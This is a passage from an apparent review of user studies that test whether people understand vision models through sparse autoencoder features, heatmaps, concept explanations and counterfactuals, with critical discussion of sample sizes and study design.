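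| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |

ViT-B still comes first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP still come last. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. Some drop is expected because the clicks came from people who had studied RISE heatmaps. Even so, the claim that training on labels produces clearer features than every kind of foundation training depends partly on the choice of heatmap. The finding that people struggled with DINOv2 and SigLIP is better supported.

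CLIP's scores for the descriptions might be biased towards its own features or reflect some of the same quirks, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. With each of them, ViT-B scored higher than the four foundation models and SigLIP scored lowest, even when SigLIP did the scoring. The scoring models, including CLIP, measure whether a description fits the pictures but cannot check it against the feature's activation on other images.

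The features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on each model from a different random starting point, 84% of DINOv2's features had a close match in the second autoencoder, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. Counting only features with a match changed the pointing scores by at most 3.3 points, so unstable features do not explain the ranking.

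### Why some models might be easier

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that went with higher scores. The strongest was locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. They measured it for a heatmap with pixel values x₁ to x_n as

H = (√n − Σ|x_i| / √Σx_i²) / (√n − 1)

In a four-pixel image, the values 1, 0, 0, 0 give H = (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1, and the values 1, 1, 1, 1 give H = (2 − 4/2)/(2 − 1) = 0. Across the six models, average locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

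Highlighting a small area plausibly helps people understand a feature. A single bright spot on a wheel suggests "wheel", but when a heatmap covers half a street, the viewer has to guess what the highlighted regions have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 at pointing.

But participants saw the same kind of heatmap that the researchers used to measure locality. If RISE works badly on a particular model, its heatmaps might be diffuse even when the features are not, and participants would do worse because the heatmaps were poor. Another reason for doubt is that in the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people understand a unit better when its activity has strong local contrast within the image, and found only weak correlations, between −0.24 and 0.14. They compared single units within each convolutional network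 and used a different measure, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the newer result. Locality may be related to how well people understand the features of these six models without being what makes those features clear.

The other property was agreement with people about broad similarities. Researchers can show people three pictures, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, ask which is the odd one out, and check whether the model's activations lead to the same answer. On THINGS, a large set of such judgments, the models that agreed more with people had features that people understood better, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. A second set gave weaker correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, which were not significant. How well people understood a model's features was not significantly related to whether the model agreed with people about fine distinctions, such as how similar two species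 of butterfly look, or focused on the same parts of an image as people do.

With only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Colin and colleagues calculated more than 30 correlations on the same six models, so one or two could easily reach that level by chance. The correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility is probably not due to chance, but those for broad similarity could be. Locality and broad agreement may also be correlated with each other, and six models are too few to separate their effects.

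The small number of models matters even more for the claim that performance and interpretability are largely independent, because the study had too few models to tell a moderate relationship from none. The researchers based this claim on finding no significant correlation between people's scores and how well the models classified images, divided them into labelled regions, or identified which regions belong to the same object. But the correlations ranged from −0.48 to −0.60 for classification and from −0.54 to −0.77 for dividing images into regions. These are not small, and they all point towards better models being harder to understand.

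### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Settling that question with human participants would be very expensive. The nine-model study cost about $12,000 and covered only a tiny fraction of the models' units, so researchers have tried to predict people's scores automatically.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, measuring how similar a unit's most activating images are to one another. To validate the approach, they had a simple program do the forced-choice task by picking the query image closest to any of the references. Its choices matched people's moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50 but less well in later ones.

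Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), used a better measure of similarity called DreamSim, which its developers had adjusted to match people's judgments. For each query image q, let Δ(q) be its average similarity to the strongly activating references minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The predicted probability of a correct answer is

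P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α[Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)]))

Here q₊ is the correct query image, q₋ is the wrong one, and α is a constant. If both query images resemble the references equally, P is 50%. A unit's score is the average of P over 20 trials.

The researchers chose α using 5% of the units that people had judged in 2023. Across all these units, the automatic score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy. A perfect method would have reached about 0.82, because 30 answers per unit give a slightly noisy estimate of that accuracy. The researchers then used the score to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two models, InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, and tested 236 new participants on them. People did better than average on the units predicted to be easy and worse than average on those predicted to be hard.

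This success also casts doubt on whether the forced-choice task measures understanding. The program predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise allows just by comparing pictures, without identifying the concept the unit responds to. People may likewise choose the photograph that looks more like the references without working out the concept. Because the program's score includes similarity to the least activating images, it can also benefit from ruling out the photograph that looks more like those.

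With that caveat, the method let Zimmermann and colleagues examine more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. Most of the difference between models came from their least understandable units. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.54. Colin and colleagues found similar correlations, from −0.48 to −0.60, when they tested people on sparse autoencoder features, but could not distinguish them from chance. Together, these results suggest that more accurate classifiers are somewhat harder to understand on average, though there are many exceptions.

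The researchers saw the same trend while training a single ResNet-50. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

Tests of two kinds of sparse autoencoder showed no systematic improvement over the original units. This seems to conflict with the human experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG16, but those experiments used a different kind of dictionary and picked one dominant feature for each unit. Nobody has yet run a large forced-choice experiment that compares both kinds of dictionary with single units in the same models.

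*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion using a different measure, the monosemanticity score. This score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the two images' activations of the feature. If the highest activation is scaled to 1, a pair with activations of 1 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.5, and a pair in which either image does not activate the feature has a weight of 0. Another network, usually DINOv2, measures how similar the images are.

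To validate the score, the researchers showed 71 people on Mechanical Turk the 16 most activating images for each of two units or features, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each of 1,000 questions. The majority chose the set with the higher score in 79% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement fell to 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose above 90% when they were far apart. The score can therefore separate very focused features from very mixed ones, but it ranks features with similar scores only slightly better than chance.

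In CLIP's last layer, the original units scored about 0.01, while sparse autoencoder features averaged between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the autoencoder, and the best scored up to 1.00. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the autoencoders. The original units had almost identical scores, probably because most photographs activate them to some extent. In that case, the weighted average covers nearly the whole collection, and the score mostly measures how similar random photographs are, regardless of which images activate the unit most strongly.

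Automatic scores can mislead in other ways. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automatic scoring of explanations for features that respond to text, warns that people could exploit shortcuts to inflate the scores. With visual features, the main risk is assuming that a feature is easy to understand because its example images look alike. A stripes feature whose natural examples are a zebra, a deckchair and a pedestrian crossing would get a low monosemanticity score because the pictures look so different, although most people would quickly see what they have in common. If the examples were all zebras, the score would be high, but people would be more likely to name the wrong concept.

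## Experiments that ask people to predict the model's decision

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict the model's answer for a new image. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. If the model calls a striped sofa a zebra, the correct prediction is "zebra". Knowing what the stripes unit responds to isn't enough to make that prediction.

Participants can score well without understanding the model. If a classifier labels animals correctly 95% of the time, anyone who knows the animals can ignore the explanations, name what they see, and predict about 95% of its answers. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing images so that the model is wrong on half of them. With two possible answers, people who just name the animal will then predict the model's answer correctly 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

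An explanation that stays on the screen during the test can also reveal the answer, as the highlighted punctuation revealed the model's errors in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Ordinary heatmaps can do this too, though less obviously. If a photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle and the heatmap covers the dog, the model probably answered "dog".

### Three tests of heatmaps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, hid the explanations during the test. They recruited 1,150 lay participants through Mechanical Turk, and their three main analyses cover the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They could look back at the studied examples, which reduced the role of memory.

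Six groups studied with heatmaps, each group using a different heatmap method. A baseline group saw only the images and the model's answers. A control group saw heatmaps of what naturally catches the eye in a picture, which contain no information about the model. If heatmaps improved scores just by making people look more carefully, this group would have improved too.

All three tasks had two possible answers, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. In the first, InceptionV1 sorted photographs of huskies and wolves, but it had learned from biased training pictures to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier separated leaves from two plant families. The researchers chose families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice finer details such as the veins. In the third, ResNet-50 separated kit foxes from red foxes, which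 it often confuses. Half of the model's answers were wrong in the husky and fox tasks, but the researchers did not do this for the leaves because they didn't expect participants to know any botany.

The researchers measured the benefit of an explanation as

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's answer for a new image x. A person who has studied K images with explanations predicts ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x), and a person who has studied the same images without explanations predicts ψ⁽⁰⁾(x). The overall Utility combines the three rounds.

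In the husky task, for example, people who had studied heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the model's answers correctly in the three rounds, an average of 82.5%. The baseline group scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Grad-CAM's Utility is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A score of 1 would mean the heatmaps made no difference.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
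|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps helped people predict the model's decisions in the husky and leaf tasks but not in the fox task. In the husky task, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. In the leaf task, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were. Each group had only about 30 people, so the other methods may have had modest benefits that the experiment didn't detect. Saliency was one of the two least useful methods for huskies and one of the two most useful for leaves, so a good result on one task doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

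The scores also make the heatmaps look less useful for leaves than they were. Utility is a ratio, so its highest possible value depends on the baseline. People without explanations already correctly predicted 75.2% of the model's answers on leaves, so perfect predictions would have given a Utility of only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for huskies. SmoothGrad closed about 40% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on leaves, and Grad-CAM closed about 54% on huskies.

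Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak, since the control group scored slightly below the baseline on two tasks and slightly above it on the third. But the control group's results show that extra attention can't explain the gains on huskies.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

The researchers considered three possible reasons why heatmaps failed on the foxes. One was that the heatmaps were unfaithful. To check this, they deleted the pixels that each heatmap marked as most important and recorded how far the model's score fell. The fox heatmaps did no worse than the others. On the tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

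The heatmaps might also have been too complicated to read. The researchers estimated their complexity from how well they compressed as JPEG files, and again found nothing unusual about the foxes.

The researchers favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. This matters little for the husky classifier, because participants mostly need to know that it relies on the background. For foxes, a heatmap may highlight the ears without showing whether the model relies on pointed ears or broad ones. As evidence, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps helped less when these regions were more similar, and in the fox task the regions were very similar for every method.

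This correlation covers six methods but only three tasks, and the tasks differ in other ways. ResNet-50's mistakes about foxes may follow no rule that anyone could learn from 15 photographs, in which case a better kind of explanation would not have helped either.

Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, discusses a different response, which is to change the model by training it to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important. For one vision transformer, this raised agreement with people from 28.7% to 72.6%, where 100% is the level at which people agree with one another, and accuracy on ImageNet also rose. Heatmaps for such a network should match people's expectations more often, but that doesn't guarantee that people can predict its mistakes.

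### Concept explanations in the same test

If heatmaps fail because they don't show what the model detects, explanations that show its concepts should work better on the fox images. Fel and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure with CRAFT, the method from the astronaut example. One group saw image crops for each concept and heatmaps of where the concepts appeared in each picture. A second group saw only the crops, and a third used ACE, an older method that also extracts concepts automatically.

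| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, crops only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, crops and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

For huskies, people who had studied the full CRAFT explanations correctly predicted an average of 94.5% of the model's answers, including the wrong ones, compared with 61.6% for the baseline group. For leaves, the explanations improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over the best heatmap. For foxes, they did no better than the heatmaps, and the people who used CRAFT scored below the baseline group.

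So missing information about what the model sees can't fully explain the failure on foxes, unless CRAFT's crops also failed to provide it. They may have, because if the model distinguishes two kinds of ear that look the same to laypeople, a page of cropped ears won't help them see the difference.

The baseline and heatmap scores were already published by Colin and colleagues, so the comparison is between groups of people tested at different times. That could explain the one-point gap for leaves, but probably not the large gap for huskies.

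Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could understand the concepts. CRAFT can split an unclear concept into narrower ones using patterns in an earlier layer. Participants saw five image crops from one class and tried to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. The 36 machine learning experts chose correctly 70.2% of the time for the original concepts and 74.8% for the narrower ones. The 37 laypeople scored 61.1% and 67.0%. The improvement was significant only for the laypeople. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the original group or the narrower one, experts and laypeople both chose the narrower one about 75% of the time.

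### When the explanation stays on the screen

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed the *HIVE* experiments around situations where people have an explanation in front of them, such as deciding whether to trust a particular answer. They recruited 950 lay participants through Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of 19 studies.

In the main task, participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each showing the model's evidence for a different class. They chose the class they thought was correct and, for two of the explanation methods, also the class they thought the model had predicted. The researchers removed the class names so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A baseline group without explanations could only have guessed, so the researchers compared the scores with the 25% expected by chance.

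The two methods in the prediction task were Grad-CAM and BagNet. BagNet is a classifier that makes a heatmap for every class, adds up the values in each one, and picks the class with the highest total.

| Explanation | Images | Predicted correctly when the model was right | Predicted correctly when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | Birds | 50.4% | 30.0% |
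| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

BagNet's heatmaps showed the answer directly, so participants only had to find the one with the most red. They found it at most about half the time, because the heatmaps for the leading classes looked so similar. This test measures whether people can read an explanation, while the test with hidden explanations measures whether they have learned something they can apply to a new image.

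Two other methods explain a decision by matching patches of the photograph to patches from training pictures. People's judgments of which patches looked alike often differed from the model's. For ProtoTree, one of the two methods, the correlation between people's and the model's similarity ratings was only 0.06. A viewer who thinks two patches match because both are blue may be wrong about why the model matched them.

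In a separate task, Kim and colleagues showed participants one answer at a time and asked whether it was correct. For birds, people accepted between 54% and 67% of the wrong answers, depending on the method. They also rated their understanding of the method slightly lower after learning how well they had done.

Critics object to parts of this design. The full ProtoTree explanation has up to ten steps, but participants made only the last two decisions because the whole tree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Colin and colleagues argue that such simplifications make comparisons unfair, since complexity can make an explanation bad. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, and that HIVE hid the activation values that part-prototype models use to reach their decisions.

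### How many concepts people can use

A concept explanation can list every concept that affects a decision, but people have to keep track of them all. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) adapted HIVE to find out how many concepts people can handle. Their explanations used words instead of pictures. For each type of scene, a formula gave every concept a positive or negative weight. In the example from the instructions, the score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky 1.85 and a person 1.03, while a road subtracts 0.87, a wall 1.75 and a building 1.94. A photograph of grass and sky scores 2.61 + 1.85 + 3.71 = 8.17. One with a building, sky, a person and a road scores 3.78 for "golf course" but 5.83 for "street", so the explanation predicts that the model will answer "street".

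The study tested 125 lay participants on a classifier that distinguishes 365 kinds of scene. Each question offered four scenes, so chance accuracy was 25%. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and a computer updated each scene's score. The researchers counted the scene with the highest score as the participant's prediction. A comparison group saw no concepts, but looked at ten example photographs for each scene and chose the scene themselves.

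| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Ten example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers used only images for which the formulas gave the model's actual answer when every concept was marked correctly. People could therefore have scored 100% just by recognising the concepts. Even with a list of eight concepts, they missed more than a quarter of those present. With each longer list, they took more time and missed a larger share.

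Predictions were only slightly more accurate with concepts than with example photographs. Most groups had 25 people and scores varied widely, so a difference of five points could have been due to chance. If concepts did help, people needed extra time to use them, and the computer did the arithmetic.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based mainly on what participants said they preferred. After seeing how often explanations of different lengths matched the model, 33% of participants chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and 6% chose 64. Prediction accuracy did not fall between 8 and 32 concepts, and no one was tested with more than 32, so the study didn't find a number at which accuracy collapses. The limit is still hard to meet, since even the smallest autoencoder in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* had 38 active features for every image patch.

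An explanation short enough to follow may still be wrong. The researchers generated explanations for the same scene classifier from two collections of labelled photographs. The most important concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with one collection, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. Participants could use either list but had no way of knowing that the choice of photographs had shaped it.

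### Explanations built from parts

Another approach is to build a model that makes its decisions in a way people can follow. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) presents a vision transformer that divides a bird into six parts and calculates the evidence from each part using only that part's pixels. It also calculates evidence from pairs of parts, then adds up all the evidence to reach a decision. In most earlier part-based transformers, information from the whole picture leaks into each part. When the researchers blanked out a part in those models, its evidence score typically stayed above 60% of the original.

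The new explanations are far more faithful. The correlation between a part's estimated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the competing methods. To test whether this helps people, the researchers ran a pilot study with 33 participants, who did not need experience with AI. The task was similar to HIVE's, with four explanations, each for a different species, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Each participant saw three birds with each method.

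| Explanation | Matched the model's answer | Picked the true species |
|---|---|---|
| New part-based model | 51.5% | 43.4% |
| ProtoViT | 46.5% | 39.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3% | 25.3% |

Participants did best with the new model on both measures, but each percentage comes from only 99 answers, so the new model's lead over ProtoViT in how often participants matched the model's decision is five answers. The researchers reported no significance test for that measure. Participants picked the true species significantly more often with the new model than with PDiscoFormer, but the differences from the other two were not significant. When participants instead judged whether a single answer was correct, they did best with Grad-CAM.

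The first column is also an imperfect test of prediction, because Tomczyk and colleagues asked participants to pick the bird's true species and told them that the model could be wrong. They then counted how often participants' choices matched the model's. A participant who correctly suspected that the model was wrong and picked another species would have lowered this score. The larger follow-up study now under way could fix this by asking participants what the model will answer.

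### Explanations that are partly wrong

These studies compare methods that differ in many ways at once, so they can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied faithfulness directly. They used wiggly line graphs instead of photographs so that participants could not rely on what they knew about animals or scenes. The researchers generated the graphs with a rule and presented that rule as an AI's decisions, without using a real model, so they knew exactly what a perfect explanation would look like.

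Each graph contained a hidden peak (class A) or valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so the important feature was hard to pick out without help. A heatmap on the graph marked this feature's location. In three of the four conditions, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so it only partly covered the important peak or valley.

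The 200 participants, recruited online, all had at least a bachelor's degree. They made 20 practice predictions, learning the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout, but its position was unrelated to the class, so participants still had to look at the line beneath it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Correct predictions | Described the right rule |
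|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower with heatmaps at 70% and 55% than with perfect ones. The result for 85% was inconclusive, since the true difference from 100% could plausibly range from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of 2. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. This suggests a threshold above 70%, below which the heatmaps were almost useless. There was no group without heatmaps, so it's unclear whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help.

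The averages don't show how much participants differed. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the model's answers, while many others stayed close to chance. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Worse explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how the model decided.

Some people predicted well without being able to say how the AI worked. Of the 23 high scorers with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to recognise the right shapes without being able to describe them, or their short answers may have left out part of what they knew. Another 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas, not the line beneath them.

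People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 55% overlap, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Participants' ratings of their understanding were somewhat related to their accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect, but otherwise mostly had little or no relation to it.

The threshold probably doesn't carry over to pictures. A heatmap that shifts from a zebra's flank to its shoulder still covers stripes, so it may not mislead a viewer. But familiar pictures can also hide an error. If a model relies on dry grass and its heatmap shifts from the grass onto the zebra, most people will find the wrong heatmap more convincing than the right one. Baer and colleagues could not test this because their AI was always right, so a correct explanation of the AI was also a correct explanation of the task. In the husky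 experiment, by contrast, a faithful explanation had to highlight something irrelevant to telling the animals apart. Real heatmaps also have errors other than sideways shifts.

The finding that perfect heatmaps were not enough is more likely to apply to pictures. These heatmaps showed people exactly where to look, and people only had to notice a peak or a valley there, yet more than half of them scored below 80%. In a photograph, the highlighted region could matter for its colour, texture, shape or position, so it should usually be harder to work out which of these the model uses.

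## Finding biases, judging a model and working with it

Suppose a network detects arthritis in knee X-rays mainly by recognising a hospital's printed tag. A doctor could predict its answers on that hospital's X-rays by diagnosing them correctly, without noticing the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use this example to ask whether explanations would help an engineer discover such a problem before the network is used. They call the tag a spurious signal because it is correlated with the right answer in the training pictures but has no meaningful connection to it.

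To test whether people can find such a signal, researchers need to know what the model relies on. Ordinary photographs make this difficult because they contain many patterns at once and some participants know more than others about what the photographs show. In an earlier experiment with pictures of horses, for example, some people began reasoning about riding equipment. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) avoided both problems with a program that draws two invented animals.

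### Biases planted in invented animals

Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and two for the legs at each end. One pair of legs always points outwards. The other pair points inwards on an animal called a Peeky and outwards on one called a Stretchy. Researchers can also set the animal's colour, posture and position, the background, and the shape of the blocks (from cubes to balls). They introduce a bias by making one of these attributes more common with one animal than with the other.

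The biases had to be difficult but possible to find. In a first test, 30 people with a degree looked at 150 pictures sorted by a classifier's output. Most (83%) recognised that the classifier relied on the animals' legs, but only 43% noticed a planted colour bias and 47% noticed a bias in how the animals were rotated.

*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) then used the animals to compare explanations. The position of the movable legs was a number from 0 to 1. Peekies had values up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so leg position could not distinguish them where the ranges overlapped. In that overlap, Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so colour could help the classifier tell them apart. Peekies also tended to have cubic blocks and Stretchies round ones, but only where leg position already identified the animal. Background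 and posture were unrelated to the type of animal.

A bias in the training pictures may not affect the network, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The R² column shows the share of variation in the output change that a linear relationship with the attribute explains.

| Attribute | Decisions reversed | R² | Correct answer in the study |
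|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | Relevant |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | Relevant |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | Relevant |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | Irrelevant |
| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | Irrelevant |

Changing the posture reversed almost as many decisions as changing the shape of the blocks, but in no consistent direction. That makes it reasonable to count posture as irrelevant, though a participant who noticed that it sometimes affected the decision would have lost a point.

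The main study had 240 participants in three groups of 80. All had a degree, watched three tutorial videos and passed comprehension tests. Each group then studied a grid of 50 images. The baseline group saw ordinary pictures in five columns, sorted by the classifier's output from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy.

The second group saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture that change the model's output. The classifier was an invertible network, so the researchers could turn its internal activity back into a picture. The network converts a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and calculates its output as

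f(x) = wᵀz + b

Adding a multiple of the weights w to z changes the output by a known amount, and running the network backwards shows the corresponding picture:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw), which changes the output by αwᵀw

For example, if w were (1, 2) and α were 0.5, the output would rise by 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 2.5. Each row of the grid showed one animal gradually changing in this way, with its legs moving, its colour shifting and its blocks becoming rounder.

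The third group saw concepts that the researchers extracted automatically by factoring a matrix of activations into two smaller ones, much as CRAFT does. Each row showed five pictures in which a concept was strong, with the regions that matched the concept highlighted.

Participants then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier and earned a bonus for every correct answer. Random guessing would score 50% on average, and marking every attribute as relevant would score 60%.

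| Group | People analysed | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted examples | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals and sorted examples did not differ significantly overall. Counterfactuals made it easier to find the colour bias, probably because people could watch the colour change in a single animal instead of comparing many. But they also changed the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as the colour. Twenty-one people noticed, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered, which accounts for nearly all the mistakes about the background in the counterfactual group. The researchers had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, so the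 results are less certain than the overall one.

The sorted examples did well for much the same reason that natural examples are a strong baseline for explaining units. People could look down a column to see what its pictures had in common, then compare it with the column at the other end. They still found the colour bias hard to detect, because many expected every picture to fit the rule and dismissed colour altogether after seeing one blue Stretchy. People who looked for tendencies coped better with exceptions.

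The concept group scored well below chance, so its explanations misled people. About four in five people in this group thought the background was relevant, and two in three thought colour was irrelevant. Careless participants can't explain this, because the researchers had excluded people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. These exclusions removed 21 people from the concept group but only 9 from the baseline group.

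### Whether the concept method was to blame

Part of the problem would affect any explanation that highlights regions. An animal's colour, posture and block shape all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting the animal does not show which of them matters. One participant wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Others expected the explanation to highlight only the legs if the legs mattered, and were confused when it covered the whole animal.

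The choice of concepts caused other problems. Sixt and colleagues took ten concepts from a layer about halfway through the network and kept the five that correlated most with the classifier's output. These correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so each concept accounted for about 4% to 12% of the variation in the output (the square of the correlation). Someone who understood a concept perfectly would still have learned little about the classifier's decision.

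The weak correlations also meant that a column labelled "more Peeky" would have contained some Stretchies, so the researchers left such columns out when presenting the concepts. The concept group therefore lacked the information about the classifier's certainty that 51 people in the baseline group mentioned in their reasoning. An experimenter could find out what concepts add by showing them alongside the sorted examples, not instead of them.

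The study can't separate these problems, and there seems to be no published replication with another concept method. A method that chose concepts for their effect on the decision might do better. In the husky-or-wolf task, people who studied CRAFT's concepts predicted the model's answers very well, but the bias in that task was in the background, where a highlight could separate it from the animal. The experiment with the invented animals is good evidence that a plausible-looking concept explanation can mislead people and that sorted examples are hard to improve on, but it is weaker evidence against concept explanations in general.

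### Looking for a known artefact

Concept explanations did help in an experiment by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method, CRP, extends an older way of making heatmaps that starts with the network's output and divides it among the units that contributed to it, layer by layer. A unit j with relevance R_j passes on to each of its inputs i the share

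R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Here z_ij is input i's contribution to the unit's sum, and z_j is that sum. If the sum is 4, with 3 from a unit for stripes and 1 from a unit for fur, and R_j is 8, then the stripes unit receives 6 and the fur unit receives 2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives an ordinary heatmap. CRP keeps only the relevance that passes through one chosen channel, so it produces a separate heatmap for each concept.

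The method also chooses natural examples by picking the photographs in which a channel contributed most to the decision, rather than those that activated it most. When the researchers examined a network's decisions about pictures of safes, the most activating photographs suggested that some channels responded to white strokes. The most relevant ones suggested written characters, and led the researchers to faint watermarks on pictures of safes, mops, whistles and several other things. One of these channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers, so removing it would have damaged legitimate decisions. The researchers found an artefact that nobody had planted, but they had built the method themselves and had no comparison group.

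For the experiment with laypeople, Achtibat and colleagues trained two versions of VGG-16, only one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. The participants, five groups of 25 people on Mechanical Turk, knew about the border and saw explanations for pictures that had it. They had to say whether the border had affected the model's prediction, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The table shows the results for CRP and for the best and worst of the four heatmap methods.

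| Explanation | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People were significantly more accurate with CRP than with any of the heatmaps, but they didn't seem to know it. The group that saw Integrated Gradients was the most confident (about 77%), despite doing little better than chance, and people rated CRP's explanations as the least clear.

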